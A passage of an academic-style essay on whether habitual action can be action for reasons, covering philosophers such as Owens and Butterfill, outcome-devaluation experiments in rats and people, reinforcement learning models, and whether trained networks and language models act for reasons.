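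In *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006), Pollard says that when we explain someone's putting the kettle on by "force of habit", we refer to a pattern of behaviour that she regularly performs in certain circumstances and that repetition has made automatic. This does not obviously compete with the explanation that she wants tea. Her wanting tea may explain what the action is for, while the habit explains why she did not have to think about it. When a driver misses her turning because she went straight on out of habit, only the habit explanation is available.

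Owens explains control over habits by comparing them with policies. Someone who adopts a policy of running every lunchtime has reasons for the whole pattern, such as living longer. If he learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure, and still runs as a matter of policy, his running no longer makes sense. A habit of taking a daily walk can form without a common reason. Someone might walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work, and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday he has the habit, and it doesn't lapse just because none of those reasons applies. Owens thinks the walk still makes sense because the walker does not judge the habit itself to be worthless. Similarly, it can make sense for Sarah to tell a particular author the truth even if she sees nothing good in doing so, as long as she does not come to think that truthfulness has no value.

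Habits and policies both exclude some reasons from consideration but not others. A runner should reconsider her run because of a tropical storm but not a summer shower. A truthful person does not think about lying to win a promotion, though she may deliberate if a murderer asks where his intended victim is. Owens adds that if the penalty for wearing clothes on a nudist beach were death, keeping them on out of habit would look compulsive.

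Owens's cases show that someone can act intelligibly without seeing any good in the particular act, but not that habit and reasons exclude each other. He says himself that habit rarely operates alone and that he chose pure cases to isolate it. His definition requires only that the agent has not deliberated about the merits of the action this time. The driver meets that condition whenever she brakes, yet the danger ahead still guides her.

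### Purpose without awareness of reasons

Some of the disagreement comes from two uses of "acting for a reason". In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He calls the first kind "information-based but unreflective" and only the second "done for reasons".

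Someone who runs for the last bus and misses it by a wide margin may be unable to say whether they were trying to reach the stop before it left or hoping the driver would see them and wait, because they felt only dismay at the thought of missing it. They could still have run for a particular reason, and would have stayed where they were without it.

Butterfill thinks that two theories of what makes something an agent's reason are each right about one of the two kinds of action. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer up a friend who likes lilies and also appreciates flowers of any sort, so that at least two considerations favour his choice. The theories differ on what makes one of these his reason. Those whom Butterfill calls Mentalists say it is the content of the state of mind on which Ashwin acts. Teleologists say it depends on the conditions under which actions of this sort normally achieve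 their purpose. In Ruth Millikan's version, earlier gifts cheered people up because they liked the flowers, and those successes help to explain why Ashwin gives flowers now.

Butterfill argues that the Mentalist must require more than a belief that causes the action. In his example, Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him and favours her because he believes she is rich, although he also thinks that favouritism doesn't impress rich people. His belief that she is rich causes him to favour her, but it isn't his reason, since he'd have to count it against doing so. To act for a reason in Butterfill's sense, an agent must see how the consideration could justify the action.

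Butterfill's evidence for unreflective purposes comes from rats that stop working for a reward they no longer want once they have encountered it again. For reflective purposes, he uses a case of weakness of will. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, knowing that bad driving won't impress her. He has a purpose, unlike a man so frenzied by the same desire that blind impulses make him overtake for none. Yet Tom acts irrationally by a standard he himself accepts, and the Teleologist, who holds that a reason is always a condition of success, cannot describe this irrationality. The example is an odd way to show that awareness of reasons matters to action, because Tom's awareness does not stop him, but it does show that only an agent aware of reasons can go wrong in this way.

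The driver's braking belongs at least to Butterfill's first kind. Whether that is enough to call it acting for a reason is partly a choice of words, but how much her braking depends on what favours it is a factual question.

### Two types of mental process

Another argument that habits exclude reasons comes from dual-process theory. In the version that Kalis and Ometto describe, Type 1 processes are automatic and do not use working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processes do use it, and are slower and more effortful. Type 1 processes run by default, and Type 2 processes intervene when needed. If habit is Type 1, deliberation is Type 2, and reasons can cause behaviour only through deliberation, then nobody who acts from habit acts for a reason.

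Bermúdez and Felletti object that "automatic" covers several properties, including being unintentional, inflexible, independent of goals and driven by a stimulus. Each comes in degrees, and a process can have one without the others. For example, people pick up a coffee cup without thinking, but they adjust their reach and grip each time to where the cup is.

*On Automaticity and Control* distinguishes between the controlled and automatic aspects of a single act. A process is controlled with respect to a feature if and only if it has that feature because the agent intends there to be a process with that feature. Otherwise, it is automatic with respect to that feature. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, which cup they reach for can be controlled while the exact angle of their wrist is automatic.

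Habit and deliberation can also work together. Kalis and Ometto cite Turner and Cacciatori, who describe habits that people actively hold in check and others that they support by deliberating. Bermúdez and Felletti discuss Pacherie and Mylopoulos's proposal that experts can decide whether to predict the results of their options from an internal model of the situation or to go "model-free" and use the practised response. On this proposal, an expert may have a good reason to rely on habit, because the practised response is quicker and takes less effort, although the model adapts better to unusual circumstances.

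A defender of the theory can reply that working memory alone marks the boundary, and that the other properties merely tend to go with it. This saves the distinction, but the distinction then no longer supports the argument about reasons. We cannot tell whether a process is sensitive to what favours the action from the fact alone that it does not use working memory.

### Rules that use little evidence

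Heuristics raise the same issue, because a rule that ignores most of the evidence seems bound to ignore reasons too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules can do very well in environments that suit them. One rule he studied with colleagues, take-the-best, can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. It goes through clues, such as whether a city is the capital or has a team in the top football league, in order of how well each has predicted size. It stops at the first clue on which the cities differ and ignores the rest. In their simulations it often predicted new cases as well as statistical methods that weigh every clue, and sometimes better. A method that estimates many weights from a small sample also fits chance patterns in that sample, and a simpler rule is less prone to this.

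The rule's success depends on how well its clues match the world. In a country whose best football teams came from small towns, the football clue would mislead. Where the clues do match, the rule gives the answers that fuller reasoning would support, and someone who knows this has a good reason to use it.

A person can use a good rule without understanding why it works. A player can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting her running to keep the angle of her gaze constant, without calculating where the ball will land. Kalis and Ometto discuss Brownstein's observation that players who catch accelerating objects say the objects fall at constant speed. Brownstein treats this as an invented reason. They answer that the player's reason for running to a spot is to catch the ball, and that her mistake about physics is no ground for doubting that she knows this.

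Emma Borg defends the wider claim that adult humans typically act for the reasons they have. In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview with Mölder (2025), she considers experiments that seem to show that heuristics and biases drive people's behaviour. She grants that if heuristics are habits that make no use of reasons, they are irrational and would threaten our idea of responsibility. But they may be rules of thumb for judging from limited evidence. Rationality may require only a good enough judgement from some of the evidence, which philosophers and psychologists call bounded rationality. If so, someone who uses a heuristic still responds to reasons, and can deserve praise or blame depending on how suitable the rule is.

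Borg also points out that we predict one another well when we assume that people act on reasons. She borrows an example from Jerry Fodor in which a lecturer says on the telephone that she will arrive on the three o'clock flight next Thursday, and both she and her host then turn up at the airport. If one of them is missing, the cause is probably the airline or the traffic. This is good evidence that people's behavior follows their reasons in a wide range of circumstances, but weaker evidence about the mental processes that produce it.

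Her defence needs an addition, because using limited evidence is not enough to separate a heuristic that tracks reasons from a mere cue. The sentence pattern that led a language model to answer "France" was also evidence of a kind, since in training it usually went with the right sort of answer. The investor who splits her money equally among funds differs from that model if she would give up the rule on learning that one of the funds was a fraud.

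### Degrees of responsiveness

All these cases differ in how broadly the response adjusts to changes in the reasons, and in whether something in the agent can interrupt it. Both are matters of degree, and a response can be high on one and low on the other.

| Response | Changes in the reasons that it follows | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| The kick when a doctor taps a knee | None | Nothing |
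| The passenger's foot on the floor | How close the danger is, but not whether there is a pedal | Noticing the movement |
| The soldiers' march in Cuba | Not the need for secrecy | A soldier who realises where he is |
| The investor's equal split | Few, while she keeps to the rule | A review of the rule |
| The driver's braking | Many, including some that she has never met | Very little in the first moments |
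| Sarah's truthfulness | Grave harm, but not her career | A judgement that truthfulness has no value |

The driver's braking adapts finely to circumstances but happens too fast for second thoughts. The investor can stop to reconsider the split, but until then takes no account of news about the funds. Each can be an intelligent way to act, so ranking them by the amount of thought involved would be a mistake.

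A response is not an action for a reason just because the agent can interrupt it. Owens remarks that he might stop biting his nails if he learned that it disgusts someone, yet he never bit them intentionally. The cause of the interruption also matters, since a person who breaks a habit on a whim has shown that she can stop, but not that she would stop when there was reason to. And if acting from habit means paying little attention, as Bermúdez and Felletti maintain, she may not notice a change that should make her stop.

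To measure the range of reasons an agent responds to, an observer has to vary what favours the action while leaving the usual cues in place. The most direct way is to remove the value of the outcome and see whether the agent carries on. Counting the situations in which behaviour changes is not enough, because behaviour can change with the cues alone. A car passenger who presses the floor as if braking responds to many differences in the traffic, though none of them gives her a reason to press it.

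## The devaluation test for habit, from rats to trained networks

Watching a hungry rat press a lever for food doesn't show whether it presses to get the food or merely because it sees the lever. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test to distinguish the two, called outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that a change in the food's value can directly change how often the rat presses only if the rat knows that pressing brings the food, and can judge the food by its current needs and use that judgement to decide whether to press.

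The test has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Some rats get moderate training and others a great deal.
2. Away from the lever, the rat either eats pellets until it wants no more or eats them and then feels sick from a dose of lithium chloride. For comparison, some rats keep their taste for the food.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses.

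After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food than for one they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued food, and researchers call this a habit.

The lever delivers nothing in the third stage because the rat could otherwise learn during the test. If each press brought food that the rat now found disgusting, even a rat acting purely from habit would soon stop pressing and would look goal-directed. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports this effect. While the lever delivered nothing, devaluation did not reduce the rats' pressing, although they visited the food tray less often, which shows that the food had lost its appeal. Once pressing brought the food again, the rats on saline pressed less, but those on eticlopride, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, did not.

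An animal can be habitual in one response but not in another. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but their licking and their checks for the reward still depended on its value. Long training doesn't always produce a habit, either. De Wit and colleagues cite work in which rats that could choose between two responses stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. A salient cue, by contrast, promotes habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the box to start each trial, and the rats responded to devaluation after one session but soon stopped doing so.

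Contingency degradation, a second test, leaves the outcome as attractive as before and changes whether the action helps to get it. Psychologists measure the link between the two as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people to press keys for coins. In training, pressing earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing earned them with probability 0.9. ΔP was now −0.3, so people who kept pressing earned less on average than they would have by not pressing.

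### Stored values and calculated values

Reinforcement learning offers a mathematical version of the contrast between habit and goal-directed action. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish model-free algorithms, which learn directly from what happens, from model-based ones, which use an internal model of what leads to what. A common model-free method stores a number Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, an estimate of the reward to come. After every action it corrects that number:

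Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + η [*r* + γ max*ₐ′* Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received and *s′* is the situation it has reached. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction, and γ, also below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the reward the agent got plus what it now expects, minus what it had expected before.

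A model-based agent works the value out when it needs it:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ₛ′* T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [R(*s′*) + γ max*ₐ′* Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

T is the agent's estimate of how likely each next situation is, and R is its estimate of the reward in that situation. The agent uses its model to look ahead. This kind of forward search also appears in the philosopher Patrick Butlin's work on reasons in machines.

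Suppose pressing a lever takes effort valued at −1 and always brings food valued at 5, after which the episode ends. Each press yields a net reward of 4. With η at 0.5, the model-free agent's stored value climbs from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and eventually settles at 4. The model-based agent calculates the same value, 1 × 5 − 1 = 4, so the two agents behave alike. Then the food becomes worthless. The model-based agent now calculates 1 × 0 − 1 = −1 and stops pressing, because doing nothing yields 0. The model-free agent has not pressed since the change, so its stored value is still 4 and it presses the lever.

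The example also shows why the food is withheld during the test. If pressing still brought the worthless food, each press would yield −1, and the stored value would drop from 4 to 1.5, 0.25 and then −0.375. After three presses the model-free agent would stop too, while an otherwise identical agent that still liked the food would stay at 4. When the lever delivers nothing, the stored value still falls, but equally for both agents, so any difference between them at test must come from the devaluation.

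Contingency degradation separates the two kinds of control less clearly than devaluation does. With Molinero and colleagues' probabilities, pressing is worth 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 both before and after the change, while the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Because rewards keep arriving during this test, an agent that only stores values can learn to wait. The two tests also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Molinero and colleagues cite rats that ignored a change of contingency after damage to hippocampal structures but still responded to devaluation.

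Looking up a stored value is faster than computing one from a model. A standard model-based method considers every action in every situation, and every situation that might follow, and repeats this until the values settle. This soon becomes impractical as the number of situations grows. But when one outcome changes, an agent that uses stored values has to relearn every value that depended on it.

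*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses Rohin Shah's example of two noughts-and-crosses programs that play identically. One searches ahead through the rules, and the other looks up each move in a huge table. A devaluation test would distinguish them. If three in a row now lost the game, the first program would change its play once it was given the new rules, while the second would keep completing rows.

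Model-free training need not produce habits. A reply to the same post points out that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned video games by model-free training, still seem fairly goal-directed. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm, which doesn't determine what the trained network computes. If the network's input shows what each outcome is currently worth, training may teach it to use that information, and it will then stop acting to get an outcome when its value falls.

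### Between the two kinds of control

The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests for both kinds of control without devaluing anything. A person first picks option A or option B. A leads to room X 70% of the time and to room Y otherwise, and B does the reverse. In the room, the person makes a second choice that may win a reward. The chances of winning drift slowly so that the person has to keep learning.

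Trials on which the less likely room comes up distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose the person picks A, lands in Y and wins. A model-free learner raises the value of A and tends to choose it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of Y and switches to B, which usually leads to Y. If it now estimates the chance of winning at 0.8 in Y and 0.4 in X, B is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52.

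De Wit and colleagues describe two studies that compared people's results on this task with their results on a devaluation test. People whose choices were more model-based adjusted better when an outcome lost its value. How model-free their choices were had no relation to their devaluation-test results, so the task seems to measure goal-directed control reasonably well but habit badly. A model-based pattern does not prove planning, because someone could learn the rule "after a win in Y, choose B" and follow it without predicting anything.

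Some agents store more than a value but less than a full model. One that uses the successor representation stores, for each situation, how often it can expect to be in every other situation afterwards:

M(*s*, *s̃*) = E[Σ*ₜ* γ*ᵗ* 1(*sₜ₊₁* = *s̃*) | *s₀* = *s*]

The term 1(…) is 1 when the agent is in situation *s̃* and 0 otherwise, so M is a count of future visits to *s̃*, with later visits weighted less. To value a situation, the agent multiplies the count for each future situation by its current reward and adds up the results.

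In this version of the lever example, a press opens a tray that contains the food, and there is no discount for delay. The agent has stored a count of 1 for reaching food after a press. When the food becomes worthless, the value of pressing falls at once to 1 × 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent passes the devaluation test. In a second test, the food keeps its value of 5, but the agent is placed beside the open tray and finds it empty. A model-based agent combines this with the fact that pressing opens the tray, and stops pressing. The agent with the stored count still has a count of 1, so it values pressing at 1 × 5 − 1 = 4 and continues. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) states that such an agent generally adapts quickly when rewards change and slowly when the consequences of actions change. An agent can therefore pass a devaluation test without working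 out the consequences of its action step by step.

### Attempts to train habits into people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that long training made people, like rats, insensitive to devaluation. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments.

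| Outcome | Participants | Shorter and longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist's electrodes |
| Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pictures of coins, with cinema vouchers for the top scorers | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
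| M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 key presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 key presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

People responded less for the devalued outcome in every experiment, and longer training did not reliably weaken this effect in any of them. In the first experiment, avoidance responses fell by 74% for the shock that could no longer occur and by 2% for the shock that still could. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but people trained for 96 trials were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those trained for 48. The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, and both gave moderate statistical evidence that training length made no difference.

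These results don't show that people lack habits. Participants kept responding for devalued outcomes to some extent, particularly for the snacks. De Wit and colleagues also cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, so three days in a laboratory may be too short. But changing the test has not revealed an effect of longer training either. In the first of Molinero and colleagues' three experiments, people cut their rate of pressing from about 0.9 to under 0.4 per second when pressing became a disadvantage, and the cut was equal for a cue with 24 blocks of training and a cue with six.

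The test can also make a goal-directed person look habitual. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some participants in the snack experiments kept pressing because they still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later, or because pressing was less boring than doing nothing. They used money instead of snacks and made one outcome cost money. Of their 107 participants, 71 clearly adjusted their responses. That group included 40 of the 52 people with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training, the opposite of the effect expected from overtraining. People who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. The correlation was modest (0.32), but it suggests that the devaluation had not worked for some of them.

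Persistence is therefore evidence of habit only if the agent has no other reason to carry on. Kant's shopkeeper, for example, charges fair prices, which bring in customers. If fair prices stopped bringing in customers and he kept charging them anyway, his pricing would count as habit under a devaluation test. It might be habit, but he might also be charging fair prices because they are fair. The test would show only that he wasn't keeping his prices fair for profit.

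People do show habits when they have no time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a task in which participants who must respond very quickly give the practised response even when it is wrong. The same people respond correctly when they have a little longer to prepare. Evidently, a practised response can be ready while slower control holds it back. For a language model, the nearest comparison might be between its answers with and without a chain of thought, although a model without one still passes its input through many layers of computation.

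### Two explanations of compulsion

Failed devaluation tests are hard to interpret in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel driven to repeat actions such as checking a lock. Claire Gillan and colleagues (2011) trained patients and healthy people to make responses for rewards. The patients learned the responses equally well but knew less about which outcome each response earned. They also more often kept responding for outcomes after learning that those outcomes were now worthless. In a later experiment, participants learned to avoid shocks. Patients did as well as healthy people after three training trials per signal, but after 30 more they made more responses than healthy people did to avoid a shock that could no longer come.

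One explanation is that patients form habits too readily. Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, argue that compulsions may come from excessive habit formation and that the irrational fears may result from the compulsions. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* describes obsessions, on this theory, as after-the-fact rationalisations. A man who says he checks the lock to keep burglars out would then be giving a reason that did not cause the checking.

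The rival explanation is that patients form ordinary habits but have weak goal-directed control, so they can't override a response that healthy people would suppress. Both explanations predict the same failure, because the test shows only which kind of control determined the response. An agent that keeps responding may have a strong habit or a poor understanding of what its action achieves.

De Wit and colleagues favour weak goal-directed control as the explanation, partly because their own experiments suggest that such tasks are barely sensitive to the strength of habits. In an earlier study, patients' failures were associated with poor knowledge of which response earned which outcome, but not with their knowledge of which cue called for which response. Brain scans during the shock task showed unusual activity in the caudate, which researchers associate with goal-directed control, but no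 difference in the putamen, which they associate with habit. Weak goal-directed control therefore seems the better-supported explanation for this disorder. It may not hold for every condition, since preliminary evidence suggests that the brain's habit network is involved in Tourette syndrome and alcohol dependence.

### Putting a trained network through the test

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a text version of the two-step task. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) summarise the result in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, writing that GPT-3's choices showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. The result is mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 is many generations behind current systems. The choices also may not reflect planning, because a rule can produce the same ones and GPT-3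 could have learned from papers about the task published years earlier.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applies a related design to seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model did the same task, such as writing an essay or a translation, under two prompts that differed only in the promised result of success. For example, one prompt might promise to save lives in a country that the model valued more highly. Judges who could not see the promise then compared the two pieces. The paper reports a gap between what models prefer and how they behave. Like a devaluation test, the design changes only the value of an outcome, but the models had not first learned an action that earned it. A model that works equally hard for both outcomes is not necessarily acting from habit, since it may already be doing its best or may not believe the promise.

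Schulz and Scheuber propose a full devaluation experiment for a trained network, which nobody had run when they published. They designed it to find out which explanation of compulsion a machine might model, but it could also detect habit in an agent. Researchers would use reward to train two identical copies of an agent to respond to cues, one briefly and the other at length. They would then devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome had lost its value or by cutting the reward for it to zero in a separate phase and letting the agent find out. The agent would receive no feedback during the test. If it kept responding for the worthless outcome, three further results would help to explain why.

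| Comparison | Prediction if goal-directed control is weak | Prediction if habit is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and long training | The agent persists after either | The agent persists only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | The agent still persists | The agent stops |

Silencing means disabling the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response. Mugan and colleagues cite similar experiments in rats, in which disrupting the dorsolateral striatum, a region that supports habits, left the animals' actions sensitive to devaluation.

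Language models raise a problem for the test that rats do not, because their training text includes descriptions of habits and of experiments on them. Under what Schulz and Scheuber call the extrapolation explanation, a model may respond as that text suggests someone in its position would. This could mimic a pass, since people in most writing stop working for things that have become worthless, or a failure, since according to textbooks long practice makes an action persist. A model that persisted only after long training would then match the excess-habit column of the table even if it had no direct pathway from cue to response.

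Schulz and Scheuber showed how easily such results can be predicted from text by returning to a published experiment. In it, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading accounts of trauma and lower again after relaxation exercises. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The scores therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was extrapolating from text or had a real anxiety-like state, since either would produce them. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, and none of those that used a machine trained on text had ruled out extrapolation.

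The proposed remedy in the devaluation experiment is a "told copy", which is the same agent before reward training, with a written description of its training history in its input. If the told copy keeps responding for the worthless outcome as the trained agent does, then reading about the training is enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, the training added something that the description did not. This second inference holds only if the copy can use such a description on some other task, since a small model might fail to use anything it was told. Even then, the inference is fairly weak, because the same information may have different effects in a model's input and in its weights.

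Where a disposition came from matters less to the question of whether an agent's behaviour tracks reasons. A person who avoids a mushroom because they read in a book that it is poisonous acts for a reason. Extrapolation is a more serious problem if the model has only recognised a familiar kind of experiment, or if the word "worthless" has become a cue to stop. Researchers could check for this by making the outcome worthless indirectly. They might pay the agent in vouchers for a shop, then let it read, among other news, that the shop has closed. An agent that stops collecting the vouchers has connected the news with the purpose of its action, though it may still be drawing on text about people who did the same.

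Silencing avoids the problem of extrapolation from the input, because the input stays the same while the network changes. But it requires researchers to distinguish the network's habitual components from its goal-directed ones, which Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge is rarely possible in current architectures. An agent trained purely by trial and error, without text, has no descriptions of habits to extrapolate from, so the behavioural comparisons are easier to interpret. They still don't narrow down the explanation much, because a network can solve such a simple task in many ways.

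## Whether a trained network can act for reasons at all

A devaluation test assumes that the agent could be acting for the sake of the outcome. Some philosophers deny that any trained network can do this, so a pass would not persuade them. Others think certain trained systems already act for reasons, because of how those systems learned and how they choose.

### How a learned response can make an agent

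Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an output of type B to be an action:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

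Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty. It learns to peck whenever its visual system enters the state that correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the state now represents pellets, and it causes the pecking because of what it represents. The bird would not have formed this connection between the state and pecking if the state had correlated with red gravel instead.

Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter, since evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. One answer is that without a learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Butlin finds it unsatisfying but grants Dretske the requirement. He objects instead that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Training gives it a pattern of activations that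 correlates with pandas, and ties that pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it pursues no goal.

Butlin adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because they help it do well over a whole episode, for instance by making later rewards possible. AlexNet learned from pictures with correct labels, and its answer to one picture did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action, and each action affects the situation the agent faces afterwards.

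Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or enter a room where pressing a button earns 10. Entering the room earns nothing in itself. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, the first press raises the button's stored value from 0 to 5. The next time the agent enters the room, the stored value of entering rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. This is more than 1, so the agent comes to enter the room because of what it can do there.

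By this standard, a base language model resembles AlexNet, because in training the next token comes from the text rather than from the model's own guess. If developers then use rewards to train the model on long tasks, where each command it issues changes what it reads next, the model seems to meet Butlin's requirement. So two networks with the same architecture could differ in whether they are agents.

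### How forward search might amount to acting for a reason

An agent in this minimal sense need not act for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes the further claim that some reinforcement learners are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". These are the ones that use a model of their environment to search forward. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

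1. A system that meets Dretske's conditions and is capable of instrumental behaviour is an agent.
2. Reinforcement learners meet Dretske's conditions and are capable of instrumental behaviour.
3. A reinforcement learner that searches forward picks an action because it represents the action as leading to an outcome it values.
4. An agent that picks an action because of such a representation acts for a reason.

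Therefore, reinforcement learners that search forward can act for reasons.

Butlin's comparison with biology suggests a reply to the objection that any goal belongs to the developers who chose the reward, not to the system. Natural selection gives a heart the function of pumping blood without anyone intending it, so a history of selection can set a standard of success. For Butlin, the kind of learning that produces instrumental behaviour distinguishes systems with goals from things that, like hearts, have only functions.

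The premise about forward search is clearly true of a program written to search. For other systems, it is an empirical question. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that appears to have learned a form of forward search despite model-free training.

The step from such a representation to a reason is the most disputable. A critic could say that forward search produces only what Butterfill calls information-based but unreflective action, in which the agent does not take what it does to be reasonable. But the same would then be true of a rat that stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Butlin assumes that agency comes in a range of forms, and he does not need to claim that the machine reflects on its reasons as an adult human can. Anyone who says that the rat presses the lever for the sake of the food needs some ground other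 than a lack of reflection to deny that the machine acts for the sake of its goal.

### Intent without planning

According to *Machine Intentions*, Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that machines cannot act, because actions require intentions. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that even model-free agents, which look up an action without planning, can have intent. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, which does not require a plan. Under this definition, someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

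A simple model-free agent has difficulty meeting the condition about belief. It might store the value 4 for pressing a lever that brings food, but it could store the same value if the lever brought water, so the number is not a belief about what pressing the lever does. A trained network may hold more information than a table of values, and some of it may be about outcomes. A model-free agent could therefore have intent, but this is no reason to expect that all of them do.

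Ashton and Franklin also argue that people act intentionally from habit. They rely on Schlosser's view that an intentional action depends on a conscious intention, which the agent may have formed long before. A model-free agent may never have formed one. Their legal argument is that laws against fraud, and against driving competitors out of business, often depend on intent, so courts could not enforce them against algorithms if algorithms never had intent. That may be a good reason for courts to treat an algorithm as having intent, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm actually has it.

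### Beliefs and desires in language models

On Davidson's account, acting for a reason requires a belief and a pro-attitude, such as a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether large language models have beliefs and desires in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They look for internal representations of the world and for stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. Using probes on its activations, researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that models' outputs depend on their internal states, and they argue that training is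 the kind of selective process that some theories of representation require.

The evidence for desires is weaker. If a model argued for an outcome in one conversation and against it in the next, its beliefs about how to achieve that outcome would serve no settled aim. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but inconclusive. Their argument does not rule out desires in principle, and agents that pursue one task for hours should provide better evidence than short conversations.

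### Sampling and choice

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, offers an argument against transformer-based systems, the family that includes most large language models:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself in this way, an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own.
3. An agent that can do this has the kind of free will that responsibility calls for.
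4. Transformer-based systems have no intrinsic intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own.

Therefore, it is a mistake to hold transformer-based systems morally responsible.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the system that has it. A thermometer's reading lacks this, because it is about the temperature only for the people who use the thermometer. In Keshet's sense, an agent takes its actions as its own if it recognises them as expressing its commitments and can answer for them.

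Much of this concerns responsibility, which acting for a reason does not require. A toddler can reach for a cup for a reason without being responsible for spilling it. But Keshet also claims, in defending the last premise, that reasons do not guide what these systems produce. He points out that a language model computes a probability for every possible token, and a separate procedure then draws one. He says that drawing at random makes the output less predictable but does not make the system its author.

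A language model's output can be random, but that doesn't settle whether reasons guide it. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and the network still computes the probabilities in the same way. Whether reasons guide the output depends on what determines those probabilities. A model might warn a patient with probability 0.98 if two drugs interact dangerously and 0.02 if they do not. Sampling will occasionally produce the wrong result, but in nearly every case the danger determines whether the model warns the patient.

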